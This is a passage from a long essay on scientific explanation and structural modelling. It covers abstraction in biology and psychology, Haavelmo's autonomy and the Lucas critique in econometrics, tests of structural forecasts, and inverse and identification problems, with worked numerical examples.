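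Levy and William Bechtel defended abstraction in 2013 with examples of *network motifs*, small patterns of connection that recur in biological networks. In one common motif, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z becomes active only when the products of both X and Y are present. If Y's product takes ten minutes to build up, a five-minute signal to X has no effect on Z, while a thirty-minute signal activates Z for the last twenty minutes. The circuit therefore filters out brief signals, and it would do the same if it were built from electrical relays. An explanation of the filtering needs to include the pattern of connections and the delay, but not the chemistry of the genes.

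In 2014, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice made a more radical claim about *minimal models*, which are so simplified that they hardly resemble any real system. In their view, the explanation comes from an argument that the differences between real systems don't affect the pattern being explained, not from features the model shares with those systems. One of their examples is R. A. Fisher's account of why so many species produce about as many sons as daughters.

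Fisher's argument starts from the fact that every offspring has one father and one mother. If 20 males and 80 females produce 160 young, the average male has 8 and the average female has 2. Parents who have sons will then get more grandchildren, so any inherited tendency to produce sons will spread until the advantage disappears. More generally, let there be M males and F females, let a son cost his parents c units of food and a daughter d, and let the next generation number G. A unit of food spent on sons yields G/(Mc) grandchildren, and a unit spent on daughters yields G/(Fd). These are equal when

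Mc = Fd

If sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, there will be equal numbers of each. If a son takes twice as many resources to raise as a daughter, there will be two daughters for every son. The argument does not depend on what the animal eats, or on whether chromosomes or nest temperature determines its sex.

Fisher's argument is a better explanation of why the ratio is so widespread than a detailed history of one species would be. But it applies to a species only if its parents face this trade-off. In some wasps, brothers compete mainly with one another to mate with their own sisters, so an extra son adds few grandchildren and mothers produce mostly daughters. The argument can leave out who mates with whom for many species, but not for these wasps.

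Another reason psychologists leave out anatomy is that the parts of their models may not match parts of the brain. In Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, a "phonological loop" retains speech sounds, a "visuospatial sketchpad" retains images, and a "central executive" coordinates them. Weiskopf, in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, calls such models physically noncommittal. Each component could depend on several brain regions, and one region could serve several components. He holds that the models can still capture real causal structure and can be enough to explain facts about memory.

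Experiments can test such a claim without a brain scanner. Weiskopf gives the example of Amos Tversky's rule for how similar people judge a to be to b:

similarity = αf(shared features) − βf(features of a alone) − γf(features of b alone)

Suppose f counts features and the weights α, β and γ are 1, ½ and ¼. If a and b share six features, a has two of its own and b has four, then the similarity of a to b is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. Swapping them gives 6 − 2 − ½ = 3½, so people should find a more like b than b like a. An experimenter can also add a shared feature and check whether judged similarity rises as the rule requires. In Weiskopf's view, systematic effects of this kind would support reading the rule as a description of a process with three separate comparisons, and not just as a summary of people's judgements.

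Matching a person's answers does not show that a model explains how the person reaches them, because a different process might give the same answers. Craver's example is a slide rule, which multiplies correctly using two sticks with logarithmic scales, a method few people use in their heads. A psychological explanation must therefore also correctly describe the steps people use.

### When further detail makes no difference

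Mazviita Chirimuuta has argued that Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement commits them to the view that more detail is always better. According to Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that they meant a model explains more if it identifies more of the *relevant* features of a mechanism, not that true details are worth adding for their own sake. Craver had already written that an ideally complete description would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings".

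Hochstein doubts that Craver and Kaplan's reply answers every critic, because some hold that adding the underlying mechanism to a network or dynamical model makes it explain less. That may be a problem of presentation, since researchers can keep the simple model alongside the detailed one. A more pressing problem is that the reply needs a way to tell which details are relevant.

Woodward's idof *conditional irrelevance* offers a criterion for how much detail an explanation needs. Suppose an outcome depends on a coarse variable, which in turn depends on finer details. The details are conditionally irrelevant to the outcome if changing them doesn't affect it as long as the coarse variable stays the same. They may still matter unconditionally, because changing them can change the coarse variable.

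If a patch of membrane has four channels, and each passes 2 units of current when open, the total current is 2k, where k is the number of open channels. When k is 2, any of six pairs of channels could be open, and each pair gives a current of 4. If channels 1 and 2 are open, closing channel 1 and opening channel 3 leaves the current at 4. Closing channel 1 alone lowers the current to 2, but only because it lowers k to 1. Which channels are open is therefore conditionally irrelevant to the current, given k.

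Now suppose that channels 1 and 2 pass 1 unit each and channels 3 and 4 pass 3 units each. With two channels open, the current can be 2, 4 or 6, depending on which two. The number of open channels, k, no longer determines the current, so an explanation of the current has to distinguish the two kinds of channel.

How much internal detail an explanation needs depends as much on the outcome being explained as on the system. In Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, the sodium conductance depends on m³h. This product is 0.1 if m is 1 and h is 0.1, and also if m is 0.5 and h is 0.8. At a given voltage, the two states give the same sodium current. But if the voltage then stays high, the conductance will fall from the first state, whereas from the second it will rise before it falls. So given their product, the separate values of m and h are conditionally irrelevant to the present current, but not to how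 the current will change.

This gives Craver and Kaplan a principled reason to omit details and gives Levy a reason to call the omission an achievement. It also answers part of Franklin-Hall's complaint by showing when a model can safely leave out the atoms. It does not determine a unique level, since several coarse variables might each be enough for the same outcome.

### Black boxes all the way down

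Even a model with the right variables has parts it does not explain. The impulse depends on conductances, these depend on channels, and a channel's behaviour depends on the protein's shape and the forces between its atoms. Opening each black box reveals more black boxes. Sadovnikov raised this regress about Bunge's drying shirt.

The usual view is that inquiry can stop once it has answered the question at hand. Craver calls a model *pragmatically complete* when it meets the demands of the context in which someone asks for an explanation. Weiskopf allows psychologists to go on dividing a component until they have nothing useful left to say about it in cognitive terms. Someone who wants to know why the voltage falls after its peak can stop at the potassium current. A pharmacologist who wants to know why a puffer fish's poison prevents the impulse has to go further. Setting gₙₐ to zero in the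 equations can represent the poison's effect, but it doesn't show which molecules could block a sodium channel.

Although the questioner chooses what to ask, the correct answer depends on facts about the fibre, such as whether the potassium current brings the voltage down. A questioner can also be satisfied when the question has not been answered. Craver warns that words such as "encode" and "process" can hide the fact that nobody knows what a part does. Biophysicists were wary of this between 1965 and 1973. Craver quotes a recollection that prominent scientists would stand up at their annual meetings and demand that anyone who said "channel" first declare that the word implied nothing about mechanism.

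An explanation with enough detail for one question may also have too little for a later one. Weinberger (2017), in *Mechanisms Without Mechanistic Explanation*, argues that studying the intermediaries between X and Y shows under what conditions X will continue to bring about Y. Someone who stops adding detail early may therefore have the right explanation for today's fibre without knowing what would make that explanation fail.

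It is also hard to know beforehand that the contents of a box do not matter. Repeated experiments give some evidence: if a fibre responds in nearly the same way to the same voltage many times, different channels have presumably opened each time, with little effect on the total current. But such trials cover only the combinations of open channels that occur without intervention. A drug that disabled half the channels and doubled the current through the rest could make the current noticeably more erratic without changing its average, and an explanation based only on the average would give no reason to expect this.

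## Structural and reduced-form models when conditions change

Economists often have to predict the effects of a change that their summary leaves out, like a physiologist who knows only a nerve fibre's average current. Governments ask them what a new tax or subsidy will do, but the policy may alter the relation they measured before it took effect. Economists were asking which relations would hold under such changes decades before Woodward made invariance a condition of explanation.

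### Haavelmo's car

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, imagines somebody testing a car on a flat, dry road. The tester could find a very accurate relation between how far down the pedal is and the top speed the car reaches, which might be all that a driver on that road needs. Haavelmo would not recommend this as a way to understand cars, because the relation does not explain the inner mechanism and could break down as soon as any working part changed.

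Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that the engine pushes the car forward with 100 newtons of force for each centimetre of pedal, g, and that the air pushes back with 0.4v² newtons at a speed of v metres per second. The car stops gaining speed when the forces balance:

100g = 0.4v², so v² = 250g

With the pedal down 3.6 cm, the car reaches 30 metres per second. On a gentle uphill slope, where gravity pulls it back with 200 newtons, the same pedal position gives 20 metres per second. The relation v² = 250g between speed and pedal position no longer holds, although the engine still delivers 100 newtons per centimetre and the air still resists with 0.4v² newtons. A worn engine would change the 100, a roof rack would change the 0.4, and either would change the 250.

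Haavelmo calls a relation *autonomous* to the extent that it would still hold if other relations in the system changed. The pedal relation has little autonomy, while the laws of friction have a great deal. He took the term from the economist Ragnar Frisch, who had complained in 1938 that the equations in Jan Tinbergen's model of the business cycle lacked this property. To compare degrees of autonomy, Haavelmo proposed imagining all the structures the economy might plausibly have and asking in what share of them each relation holds. A relation derived by combining others can never be more autonomous than the ones it came from, and is usually less so.

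A relation may also hold for years without being autonomous, because nothing has disturbed it. Haavelmo thought this was especially likely to mislead economists. A factor that could strongly affect an outcome may show no effect in the records because it has hardly varied. An economist who drops the factor gets a simpler equation that fits the records just as well, but then finds an unexplained "break in structure" when the factor changes.

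### A market with a tax

Let buyers pay a price p for some good, and let sellers hand over a tax t on each unit, so that they keep p − t. Suppose that demand and supply are

q = 100 − 2p

q = −20 + 4(p − t)

where q is the quantity sold. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives 6p = 120 + 4t, and so the reduced form is

p = 20 + (2/3)t

q = 60 − (4/3)t

Without a tax, the price is 20 and buyers buy 60 units. A tax of 6 raises the price to 24 and lowers the quantity to 52.

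If the government has charged different taxes in the past while the behavior of buyers and sellers stayed the same, an economist can estimate the reduced form directly from the records. The economist can then use it to forecast the effect of another tax correctly without knowing that the slopes are 2 and 4. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, compares such a forecast to looking up an entry in a table.

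Now suppose that a rival product disappears and buyers become less sensitive to price, so that demand is q = 100 − p. The supply equation stays as it was. Solving again gives

p = 24 + (4/5)t

q = 76 − (4/5)t

With a tax of 6, the price is 28.8 and the quantity 71.2. The old reduced form still predicts 24 and 52. Only one equation in the structural model changed, but both equations in the reduced form are now wrong. An economist with the structural model could replace the demand equation and solve again, but only if they knew about the rival product. Otherwise they would also predict 24 and 52.

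Haavelmo's measure of autonomy is easy to apply here. If the demand slope can be 1 or 2 and the supply slope 2 or 4, with everything else fixed, there are four possible markets. The original demand and supply equations each hold in two of them, but the original reduced form holds in only one.

### Marschak's maxim

Jacob Marschak, like Haavelmo, belonged to the Cowles Commission, the research group that developed structural econometrics. In 1953 he argued that knowing the structure becomes valuable when a government wants to try something new. If nobody has ever taxed the good, the table has no entry for a tax t. But past changes in incomes and costs may have moved the price enough for an economist to estimate the slopes of demand and supply, and the economist can then add the tax to the supply equation.

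Heckman points out that this forecast also requires a second step, connecting the new policy to something that has varied before. In the market above, sellers who keep 18 after paying a tax of 6 out of a price of 24 should offer as many units as sellers who faced a price of 18 with no tax. If so, past price changes can help predict the effect of a new tax. Some policies have no such link to the past. If a government began to set taxes at random in an economy where firms had never known that kind of uncertainty, even perfect knowledge of the old structure would not be enough to predict how they would respond.

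Marschak also saw that different decisions call for different amounts of structure. Write b for the slope of demand and d for the slope of supply. Each unit of tax then raises the price by

d/(b + d)

This number depends only on the ratio of the slopes, so the ratio is enough to predict how far a tax will raise the price. Slopes of 2 and 4 give ⅔, and so do slopes of 1 and 2. But the fall in quantity for each unit of tax is bd/(b + d), which is 4/3 for the first pair of slopes and ⅔ for the second, so predicting tax revenue requires more than the ratio. The demand curve alone is enough to calculate how much buyers would lose if a regulator fixed a higher price.

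Heckman later named this principle Marschak's maxim. In *Comparing IV With Structural Models*, Heckman and Urzua (2010) state it as a rule for choosing statistical methods by how well they answer a well-posed economic question with minimal assumptions. Under this rule, structural modellers err when they estimate more than their question requires, and so does anyone who starts from an effect that is easy to measure and only then asks whether it matters.

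In 1962 Leonid Hurwicz, another economist associated with the Cowles Commission, argued that whether a relation is structural depends on which changes are expected, so even Y = 6X is structural if only X will change. In the market example, if buyers may change, the supply equation is still structural but p = 20 + (2/3)t is not. The original demand equation failed when the rival product disappeared, and predicting that failure would require a model of how people choose between the two products. That model would have its own limits. Haavelmo had already remarked that any system of relations might follow from a more basic and more autonomous one.

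### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s economists were running large models of national economies, and many used them to advise governments on inflation. The models implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such simulations could not, even in principle, give useful information about the consequences of alternative policies.

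To see the problem, suppose that unemployment U depends on the gap between actual inflation π and the inflation that people expected, πᵉ, with all three in per cent:

U = 6 − ½(π − πᵉ)

If people have expected 2% inflation for many years, the equation U = 7 − ½π will fit the records of unemployment and inflation perfectly. A government would conclude from this equation that 4% inflation brings unemployment down to 5%. It would for a while, but once the government holds inflation at 4%, people come to expect 4%, which changes the equation and returns unemployment to 6%.

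Lucas generalized the argument. Firms and households act partly on what they expect, so their decision rules depend on how the variables they care about usually move. A new policy changes how those variables move, and sensible people will change their rules in response. The standard theory of economic policy assumed that the rules would stay the same.

Consumer spending was Lucas's first example. In the theory he used, households base their spending on *permanent income*, the steady yearly income they would value as much as the uneven income they expect. Suppose a household spends 90% of its permanent income and values a dollar next year at 95 cents today. A single $100 bonus is worth the same to it as $5 a year forever, so the bonus increases yearly spending by $4.50, while a $100-a-year raise that is certain to last increases it by $90.

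Usually a household can't tell whether a change in its income will last. Lucas drew on work by John Muth, in which the best forecast of future income is a weighted average of past incomes, and the latest year counts for more when changes have tended to last. An extra $100 would raise the household's spending in the first year by about $22 if the weight on the latest year were 0.2, and by about $73 if it were 0.8. If a new policy made changes in income more lasting, the same consumers would move from $22 towards $73, so an economist who had carefully measured the $22 would be wrong to treat it as a fixed fact about them.

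Lucas had some indirect evidence that the equations drifted. Forecasters ignored data from before 1947, though more data should have sharpened their estimates, and they kept refitting their equations. They also shifted their forecasts up or down to offset recent errors. He did not blame them for these practices, which made short-term forecasts more accurate, and he praised those forecasts. He objected that people took their success as a reason to trust the same models about policy.

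According to Heckman, the error Lucas identified is leaving out a variable, namely expectations. A model without them will seem to have unstable equations whenever a policy or an outside shock changes what people expect. This makes the Lucas critique a special case of Haavelmo's point about autonomy, and Lucas himself said that Marschak and others had anticipated most of it. Lucas showed that a policy can change an equation, but whether it changes it enough to matter is a question for data. Heckman calls the evidence that policy shifts altered the fitted models "at best mixed", although the oil and other supply shocks of the 1970s certainly disrupted them.

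Many economists responded by looking for parameters that no policy should affect, such as how much people value leisure or how patient they are. Rust (2014), who builds structural models himself, writes in *The Limits of Inference with Theory* that one limit of these models is that there may be no truly policy-invariant parameters. He adds that many economic theories allow several outcomes in the same circumstances without determining which will occur.

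### The case for research design

Structural models also had a poor record by the time Lucas wrote. Their builders had to decide which variables to leave out of each equation, and in 1960 the economist T. C. Liu argued that economic theory did not justify those omissions. Simple rules often forecast better than the elaborate models. Heckman concedes that economic data have yielded few stable structural parameters, and that most economists do not find the estimates credible.

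Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke drew a different lesson from this record in a 2010 article on what they called the "credibility revolution" in economics. They argued that empirical work had improved mainly because economists had found better research designs, and that better modelling had contributed little. Some researchers ran randomised trials, and others looked for events that come close to one, such as a lottery for school places or a rule that gives a benefit to everyone below a sharp cutoff. With a good design, the comparison between people who were offered the treatment and people who were not is convincing even to a reader who rejects every theory of how people make decisions.

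But the answer is narrower. A trial of a $50 subsidy estimates the effect of $50 in the places where it ran, and running more trials with other amounts soon becomes expensive. Angrist and Pischke replied to this objection that all evidence about causes comes from a particular time and place, and that the remedy is to collect more of it in other settings. That is reasonable when the question can wait. But a government that must choose next year's subsidy from a dozen untried schedules has to extrapolate, and building a structural model at least requires writing down the assumptions behind the extrapolation.

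Raj Chetty proposed a middle way in 2009, in *Sufficient Statistics for Welfare Analysis*. For some questions about whether a policy makes people better or worse off, theory shows that many different structures lead to the same answer as long as they agree on one or two measurable effects. He called those effects *sufficient statistics*. The tax of 6 provides a simple case. It stops 8 units from changing hands. For the first of those units, buyers were willing to pay almost nothing more than it cost sellers to supply, and for the last they were willing to pay 6 more, so the average loss is 3 a unit and the total is

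½ × 6 × 8 = 24

The tax revenue doesn't count as a loss, because the government can spend it or give it back. If the demand slope were 4 and the supply slope 2, the tax would also reduce sales by 8 units, and the loss would again be 24. An economist who has measured the fall in quantity can therefore calculate the loss without knowing which pair of slopes the market has.

The method combines a reduced-form measurement with enough theory to identify which effect to measure. But the sufficient statistic is no more autonomous than any other reduced-form number. When the demand slope falls to 1, the same tax reduces the quantity traded by only 4.8 units, and the loss is 14.4. The measured effect is also a poor guide to taxes far outside the measured range, unless demand and supply are linear.

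### Forecasts put to the test

A job-training experiment did the most to discredit statistical models in this dispute. In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme in the United States randomly selected eligible applicants who had great trouble finding work and gave them temporary jobs. In 1986, Robert LaLonde used the results to check what economists would have concluded without the random selection. He kept the trainees but replaced the real control group with people from two national surveys.

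The experiment showed that men who had been through the programme earned about $900 more in 1978 than the men it had turned away. LaLonde found that the trainees earned about $15,600 less than men from one of the surveys and about $8,900 less than men from the other, because most men in the surveys had been much better off to begin with. He then applied the standard statistical corrections for such differences. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2020) recounts that the corrected estimates disagreed with one another and often lay far from the experimental result.

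Economists still disagree about how far these corrections can be trusted. In 1989, James Heckman and Joseph Hotz proposed testing each correction on earnings from before the programme, when its true effect was zero, and rejecting any that found an effect. They concluded that this removed the estimates that clashed with the experiment, but Todd and Wolpin say that a wide range remained. Work on a later training programme found that the corrections did well only when trainees and the comparison group answered the same surveys and lived in the same local labour markets, and when researchers knew a good deal about why people joined. In 2024, Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu reanalysed LaLonde's data with modern methods and got estimates that agreed much better with one another, but they warned that agreement alone did not make the estimates correct.

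LaLonde's study strengthened the case for randomised trials. It is weaker evidence against structural forecasting, because he tested methods for estimating the effects of an existing programme, whereas Marschak wanted structural models to predict the effects of programmes that did not exist yet.

Daniel McFadden made a forecast of that second kind. Before BART, the rail system of the San Francisco Bay Area, went into service, he and his colleagues asked commuters how they travelled to work, and fitted a model in which each person chooses the most attractive way to travel. Attractiveness V depends on things like time and cost, plus a random element for everything else. In the simplest version, the share of commuters who choose option i is

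e^(Vᵢ) / (sum of e^V over all the options)

If driving has a V of 1 and the bus a V of 0, then 73% drive and 27% take the bus. Suppose a new train's timetable and fares give it a V of −1. The model predicts that 9% of commuters will take the train, 66.5% will drive and 24.5% will take the bus. The forecast is possible because the train is a new combination of familiar qualities. It also depends on the assumption that the train attracts the same proportion of drivers as of bus passengers, which might well be false.

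McFadden reported in his Nobel lecture that the model had predicted that BART's share of commuters would be 6.3%. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual share was 6.2%. He added that such accuracy was partly luck, given the forecast's margin of error. In 1992 Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise ran a similar test at a large American company that had offered older workers a temporary bonus for retiring. They fitted several models to data from before the offer, and the structural models predicted who would leave much more accurately than the reduced-form ones.

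Todd and Wolpin tested a structural model against a randomised trial in Mexico. From the late 1990s, the Progresa programme paid poor rural families whose children attended school. The government chose 506 villages for the trial and randomly assigned 320 to receive the payments early, while the other 186 waited. In Todd and Wolpin's model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and which of their children to send to school. They fitted the model without data on how families behaved while they were receiving the subsidy, then compared its forecasts with the trial's results.

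Todd and Wolpin use an example about welfare benefits to explain how researchers can learn the effect of a payment from families who never received it. One woman has $100 a week whether or not she works and could earn another $400, so she has $100 if she stays at home and $500 if she works. If the government offers $150 a week to women who do not work, her choice is between $250 and $500. A second woman, who is offered no benefit, has $250 a week of her own and could earn another $250, so she faces the same choice. If the two women have similar tastes, the second woman's behaviour predicts how the first will respond to the benefit. In Mexico, differences in what children could earn played a comparable part. A family gives up less by sending a child to school if the child's wages would be low, just as it does if the subsidy replaces some of those wages.

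The logic fails if the programme introduces a factor that played no part in earlier choices. For instance, some women may feel ashamed to take welfare, and researchers cannot estimate how many from data on people who were never offered it. A model fitted only to the control group would then overstate how many women stop working.

The forecasts for Mexico roughly matched the effects the trial had measured, and Rust calls them reasonably accurate. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to study untried subsidies and found a schedule that should keep children in school longer at about the same cost. Rust notes that Angrist and Pischke might credit the experiment instead, since the trial persuaded other governments to copy the programme. He thinks it is still unclear whether structural models have made policy forecasts much more reliable, because there are few clear successes in policymaking.

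One weakness of the Mexican test is that other researchers had already published the trial's results, so readers have to trust that they did not influence the choice of model. Modellers who can see all the data tend to keep adjusting their models until the fit looks good. Frank Schorfheide and Wolpin showed in 2016 that a government may therefore get better forecasts by withholding part of the data from its modellers.

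Before the Boston school district changed which schools families could apply to, Parag Pathak and Peng Shi put their forecasts of the effects on record. They compared those forecasts with the outcome in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (2021). For one of the two school grades they studied, a simple rule of thumb did as well as their structural models, mostly because they had misjudged which families would apply that year. When they put in the actual applicants, the structural models predicted the families' choices better than the simple rule did.

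## The inverse problem of recovering a mechanism from its behaviour

Forecasting with a structural model requires knowing the structure, and often the only evidence for it is a record of inputs and outputs. Inferring what produced such a record is an *inverse problem*. Bunge discussed inverse problems in a chapter, *From Z to A* (2006), and a long article, *Inverse Problems* (2019). Marone quotes his definitions in *On the Kinds of Problems Tackled by Science, Technology, and Professions*. A *direct problem* goes from premises to conclusions or from causes to effects, and an inverse problem goes the other way.

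Predicting the symptoms of a known illness is a direct problem, and diagnosing an illness from its symptoms is an inverse one. In the metal case, calculating the output from the two amplifiers' *gains*, the factors by which they multiply a voltage, is direct, and working out the gains from the output is inverse. A direct problem like this has one answer, but an inverse problem may have many or none. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, gives the example of trying to calculate a captain's age from the height of the ship's mainmast.

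### Well-posed problems

Early in the twentieth century the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions that a *well-posed* problem meets:

1. A solution exists.
2. There is only one solution.
3. A small change in the data changes the solution only a little.

Inverse problems often break at least one of them. The University of Waterloo's introductory web page *Inverse Problems* describes a knight who tries to work out from footprints what kind of dragon he is hunting. The task is difficult if several kinds leave similar prints, and a little mud in the prints makes it impossible.

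No solution exists when an engineer asks for a design that cannot be built from the available parts. The same can happen when a scientist considers too few mechanisms. For example, if the metal case's output levels off at high voltages, no chain of two perfect amplifiers fits the measurements.

The mathematician Cornelius Lanczos published a striking example of instability in 1956. Suppose that the concentration of a drug in the blood follows the curve

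0.0951e^(−t) + 0.8607e^(−3t) + 1.5576e^(−5t)

which is a sum of three processes that die away at different rates. Lanczos found that a sum of only two fits almost as well:

0.305e^(−1.58t) + 2.202e^(−4.45t)

Both curves start near 2.5 and never differ by as much as 0.01. A pharmacologist whose measurements have errors of that size can't tell whether there are two processes or three, and would get the rates wrong if they assumed two. A more precise instrument would distinguish the two curves, but better measurements of the same kind don't help when a problem violates the uniqueness condition.

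### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

Two stages in series with gains of 2 and 3 give Y = 6X, and so do stages with gains of 1 and 6. The first gain can be any nonzero number a, as long as the second is 6/a. A system whose output takes time to respond gives the observer a whole curve to study, which might reveal more about its interior.

Replace the amplifiers with two filters, circuits that smooth out sudden changes. The output of a simple filter moves towards its input at a speed proportional to the gap between them. Its *time constant* is the time it takes to cover 63% of the gap after a sudden change. If a filter with a time constant of 5 seconds feeds one with a time constant of 1 second, the equations are

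5 dM/dt = X − M

dY/dt = M − Y

The equation for Y can be rearranged as M = Y + dY/dt. Putting this in place of M in the other equation gives

5 d²Y/dt² + 6 dY/dt + Y = X

Here 5 is the product of the time constants and 6 is their sum. Neither depends on which filter comes first, so swapping the filters leaves the relation between X and Y exactly as it was. The voltage between them does change. Suppose that both filters start at zero and the input jumps to 1 volt:

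| Seconds after the jump | Output, in either order | Voltage between, 5 s filter first | Voltage between, 1 s filter first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

An engineer who did not open the case could apply any other input for any length of time, and the outputs of the two arrangements would still match.

A third circuit also matches. It sends the input to both filters in parallel, then subtracts 1/4 of the 1-second filter's output from 5/4 of the 5-second filter's. After one second this gives 1.25 × 0.181 − 0.25 × 0.632, or about 0.07, and it agrees with the other two circuits at every other moment as well. Neither filter feeds the other in this circuit, so we can't even tell from the record of inputs and outputs whether the case contains a sequence of steps.

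Rudolf Kalman and other engineers worked out the general result in the 1960s for *linear* systems, in which the effects of different inputs simply add up. Let s be a list of internal variables, and write the system as

ds/dt = As + BX

Y = Cs

where A, B and C are tables of fixed numbers. A model of this kind is *minimal* if no model with fewer internal variables has the same input-output relation. Any two minimal models with the same relation differ only by a *change of coordinates*, which means that each variable in one model is a fixed mixture of the variables in the other. Algebraically, one can choose any invertible table T and replace A with TAT⁻¹, B with TB and C with CT⁻¹, and no measurement of the output will show the difference.

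The two filters give an example of such a mixture. If M is the voltage between the filters when the 5-second one comes first, the voltage between them in the other order is 5M − 4Y. After one second this is 5 × 0.181 − 4 × 0.0686 = 0.63, as in the table. An engineer with the wrong model can therefore calculate the actual voltage between the filters without knowing that any point in the case has that voltage.

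A minimal model also leaves out every part that the input cannot affect, which engineers call *unreachable*, and every part that cannot affect the output, which they call *unobservable*. A lamp that lights up with the input but feeds nothing else is unobservable, and the case might contain a thousand of them.

The data still limit which mechanisms are possible. In this example, any linear model needs at least two internal variables, and the time constants 5 and 1 appear in all three circuits. In a nonlinear system, the output can also reveal the order of the steps. For example, doubling a number X and then squaring the result gives 4X², while squaring first gives 2X².

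### Identification in the tax market

Econometricians call the problem of finding which structures fit the data *identification*. In Heckman's very general definition, a researcher starts with every model they think worth considering and keeps those that fit the data. If the answer to the researcher's question is the same in all the remaining models, the data and assumptions together identify that answer, even if the models differ in other ways. In the metal case, Y = 6X identifies the product of the gains but neither gain alone.

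In the market with a tax, the reduced form was p = 20 + (2/3)t for the price and q = 60 − (4/3)t for the quantity. If the government had never changed the tax, the records would contain a single point, a price of 20 and a quantity of 60, and countless pairs of demand and supply lines cross there. Changes in the tax help because the tax does not appear in the demand equation. When the tax moves the price, buyers move along an unchanged demand line, whose slope is

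(−4/3)/(2/3) = −2

This works only if the tax affects buyers through the price alone. A tax on sugar might also lead people to think that sugar is bad for them, and then the ratio would mix that effect with the response to price.

The slope of supply is harder to find, because the supply line shifts whenever the tax changes. Write supply as q = c + dp − et, with c, d and e unknown. To match the reduced form, the numbers must satisfy

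e = 4/3 + (2/3)d

c = 60 − 20d

If d is 4, then e is 4 and c is −20, which gives the original supply equation. But if d is 1, then e is 2 and c is 40, and the equation q = 40 + p − 2t fits every record equally well. To choose between them, the economist can assume that sellers care only about the price they keep, p − t. Then e must equal d, which happens only when d is 4.

The choice matters when something other than the tax changes. Suppose there is no tax and buyers' incomes rise, so demand becomes q = 130 − 2p. With the original supply equation, the price settles at 25 and the quantity at 80. With the rival equation, the price settles at 30 and the quantity at 70. The rise in income would also provide the missing evidence, because it shifts demand without shifting supply. If the price rose from 20 to 25 and the quantity from 60 to 80, the slope of supply would be 20/5 = 4. The economist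 would then have two ways to estimate the same number, and a disagreement between the estimates would show that an assumption was false.

Delatte, in *The Role of Unobservables in Statistics and Econometrics*, treats a wide range of statistical models with unobservable variables as inverse problems, and argues that the unobservables give these models whatever explanatory power they have. If that is right, researchers who drop the unobservables to avoid the inverse problem also give up the explanation. The problem is constant in the human sciences, where, as Sampaio notes, the available evidence often allows different interpretations of the structure behind a correlation.

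### Mimicry in psychology

Psychologists have argued about how to infer a mechanism from behaviour since at least the 1970s, partly because of an experiment on mental images. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether both showed the same object. People took about a second longer to answer for every 60 degrees that one figure was turned from the other. Many psychologists concluded that people rotate a picture in their minds. Others thought that the mind stores descriptions, such as a list of which block is attached to which, and that the picture is at most a by-product.

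The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour alone could not settle the dispute. A theory of mental imagery has to specify both a form of representation and the processes that act on it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Suppose every mental picture corresponds to one list, and converting in either direction loses no relevant information. For each operation on pictures, the rival theory can include an operation on lists that gives the same result as converting the list to a picture, carrying out the original operation, and converting back. The two theories then predict the same answers. Kalman's TAT⁻¹ has the same form: it converts the variables, applies the original table, and converts them back.

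Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn both published critiques of Anderson's argument in 1979. One difficulty is that converting back and forth should take time, and reaction times were the main evidence. A defender of lists can say that the mind does all three steps in a single operation, which takes exactly as long as the measured reaction times. That restores the match, but the idea of a list gave no reason to expect an extra second for every 60 degrees. Anderson was right that the match is possible in principle, but it doesn't follow that the two theories are equally believable.

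Some cases of mimicry look less contrived. Saul Sternberg found in 1966 that when people hold a few digits in memory and judge whether another digit is among them, each extra digit in memory adds about 38 milliseconds to the response time. He inferred that they compare the new digit with the remembered ones one at a time. In the early 1970s James Townsend showed that comparing them all at once could give the same times if the comparisons share a limited capacity. With four digits, each comparison gets a quarter of the capacity, and the first finishes after 38 milliseconds on average. The remaining comparisons then share the whole capacity, so each later one finishes an average of 38 milliseconds after the one before it. All four take about 152 milliseconds, as they would one at a time. Under a suitable assumption about how the comparison times vary at random, the two models predict the same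 full distribution of response times.

### Whether an algorithm can find a mechanism

Bunge (2004), in *How does it work?*, argued that mechanisms are largely or totally imperceptible, so scientists have to conjecture them, and that no algorithm can do this for them. In Marone's version of the argument, a hypothesis goes beyond the data by extending from a sample to all possible cases, by using concepts such as mass or natural selection that do not occur in the data, or by doing both. No rule leads from data to a concept that is absent from them, so somebody has to invent it. In McGill News' *The Philosophical Physicist*, Bunge told an interviewer that nobody can study reality just by looking at it.

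Scientists turn the inverse problem into direct ones by inventing a mechanism, working out what it would cause, and checking whether that happens. In a passage that Marone quotes, Bunge illustrates this with adult mammals that cannot tolerate milk. They do not make enough lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, and Bunge attributes this to the lack of a gene. Researchers who suspect a gene can then work on the direct problem of finding out which enzyme it helps to make.

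His example shows why such checks matter. If people who cannot digest milk lacked the gene, a laboratory that examined their DNA would find it missing or broken. In most of them the gene is intact but becomes less active after early childhood, so the conjecture is wrong for them. Testing a direct consequence can therefore refute a conjecture, but passing the test does not establish it if rival conjectures have the same consequence, just as all three filter circuits pass every test of the output.

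Bunge's description of conjecture and test fits much research, including Hodgkin and Huxley's, but his claim about algorithms is more doubtful. In 1966 B. L. Ho and Kalman published a procedure that constructs an internal model of a linear system from its behaviour. It arranges the system's response to a brief pulse in a table, counts the independent rows to find the smallest possible number of internal variables, and calculates A, B and C. Newer versions can handle noisy data. Applied to the filters, such a procedure would find two internal variables and time constants of 5 and 1 seconds without anyone having to guess, but it would not find the order of the filters. It also works only because an engineer has already decided to consider linear models.

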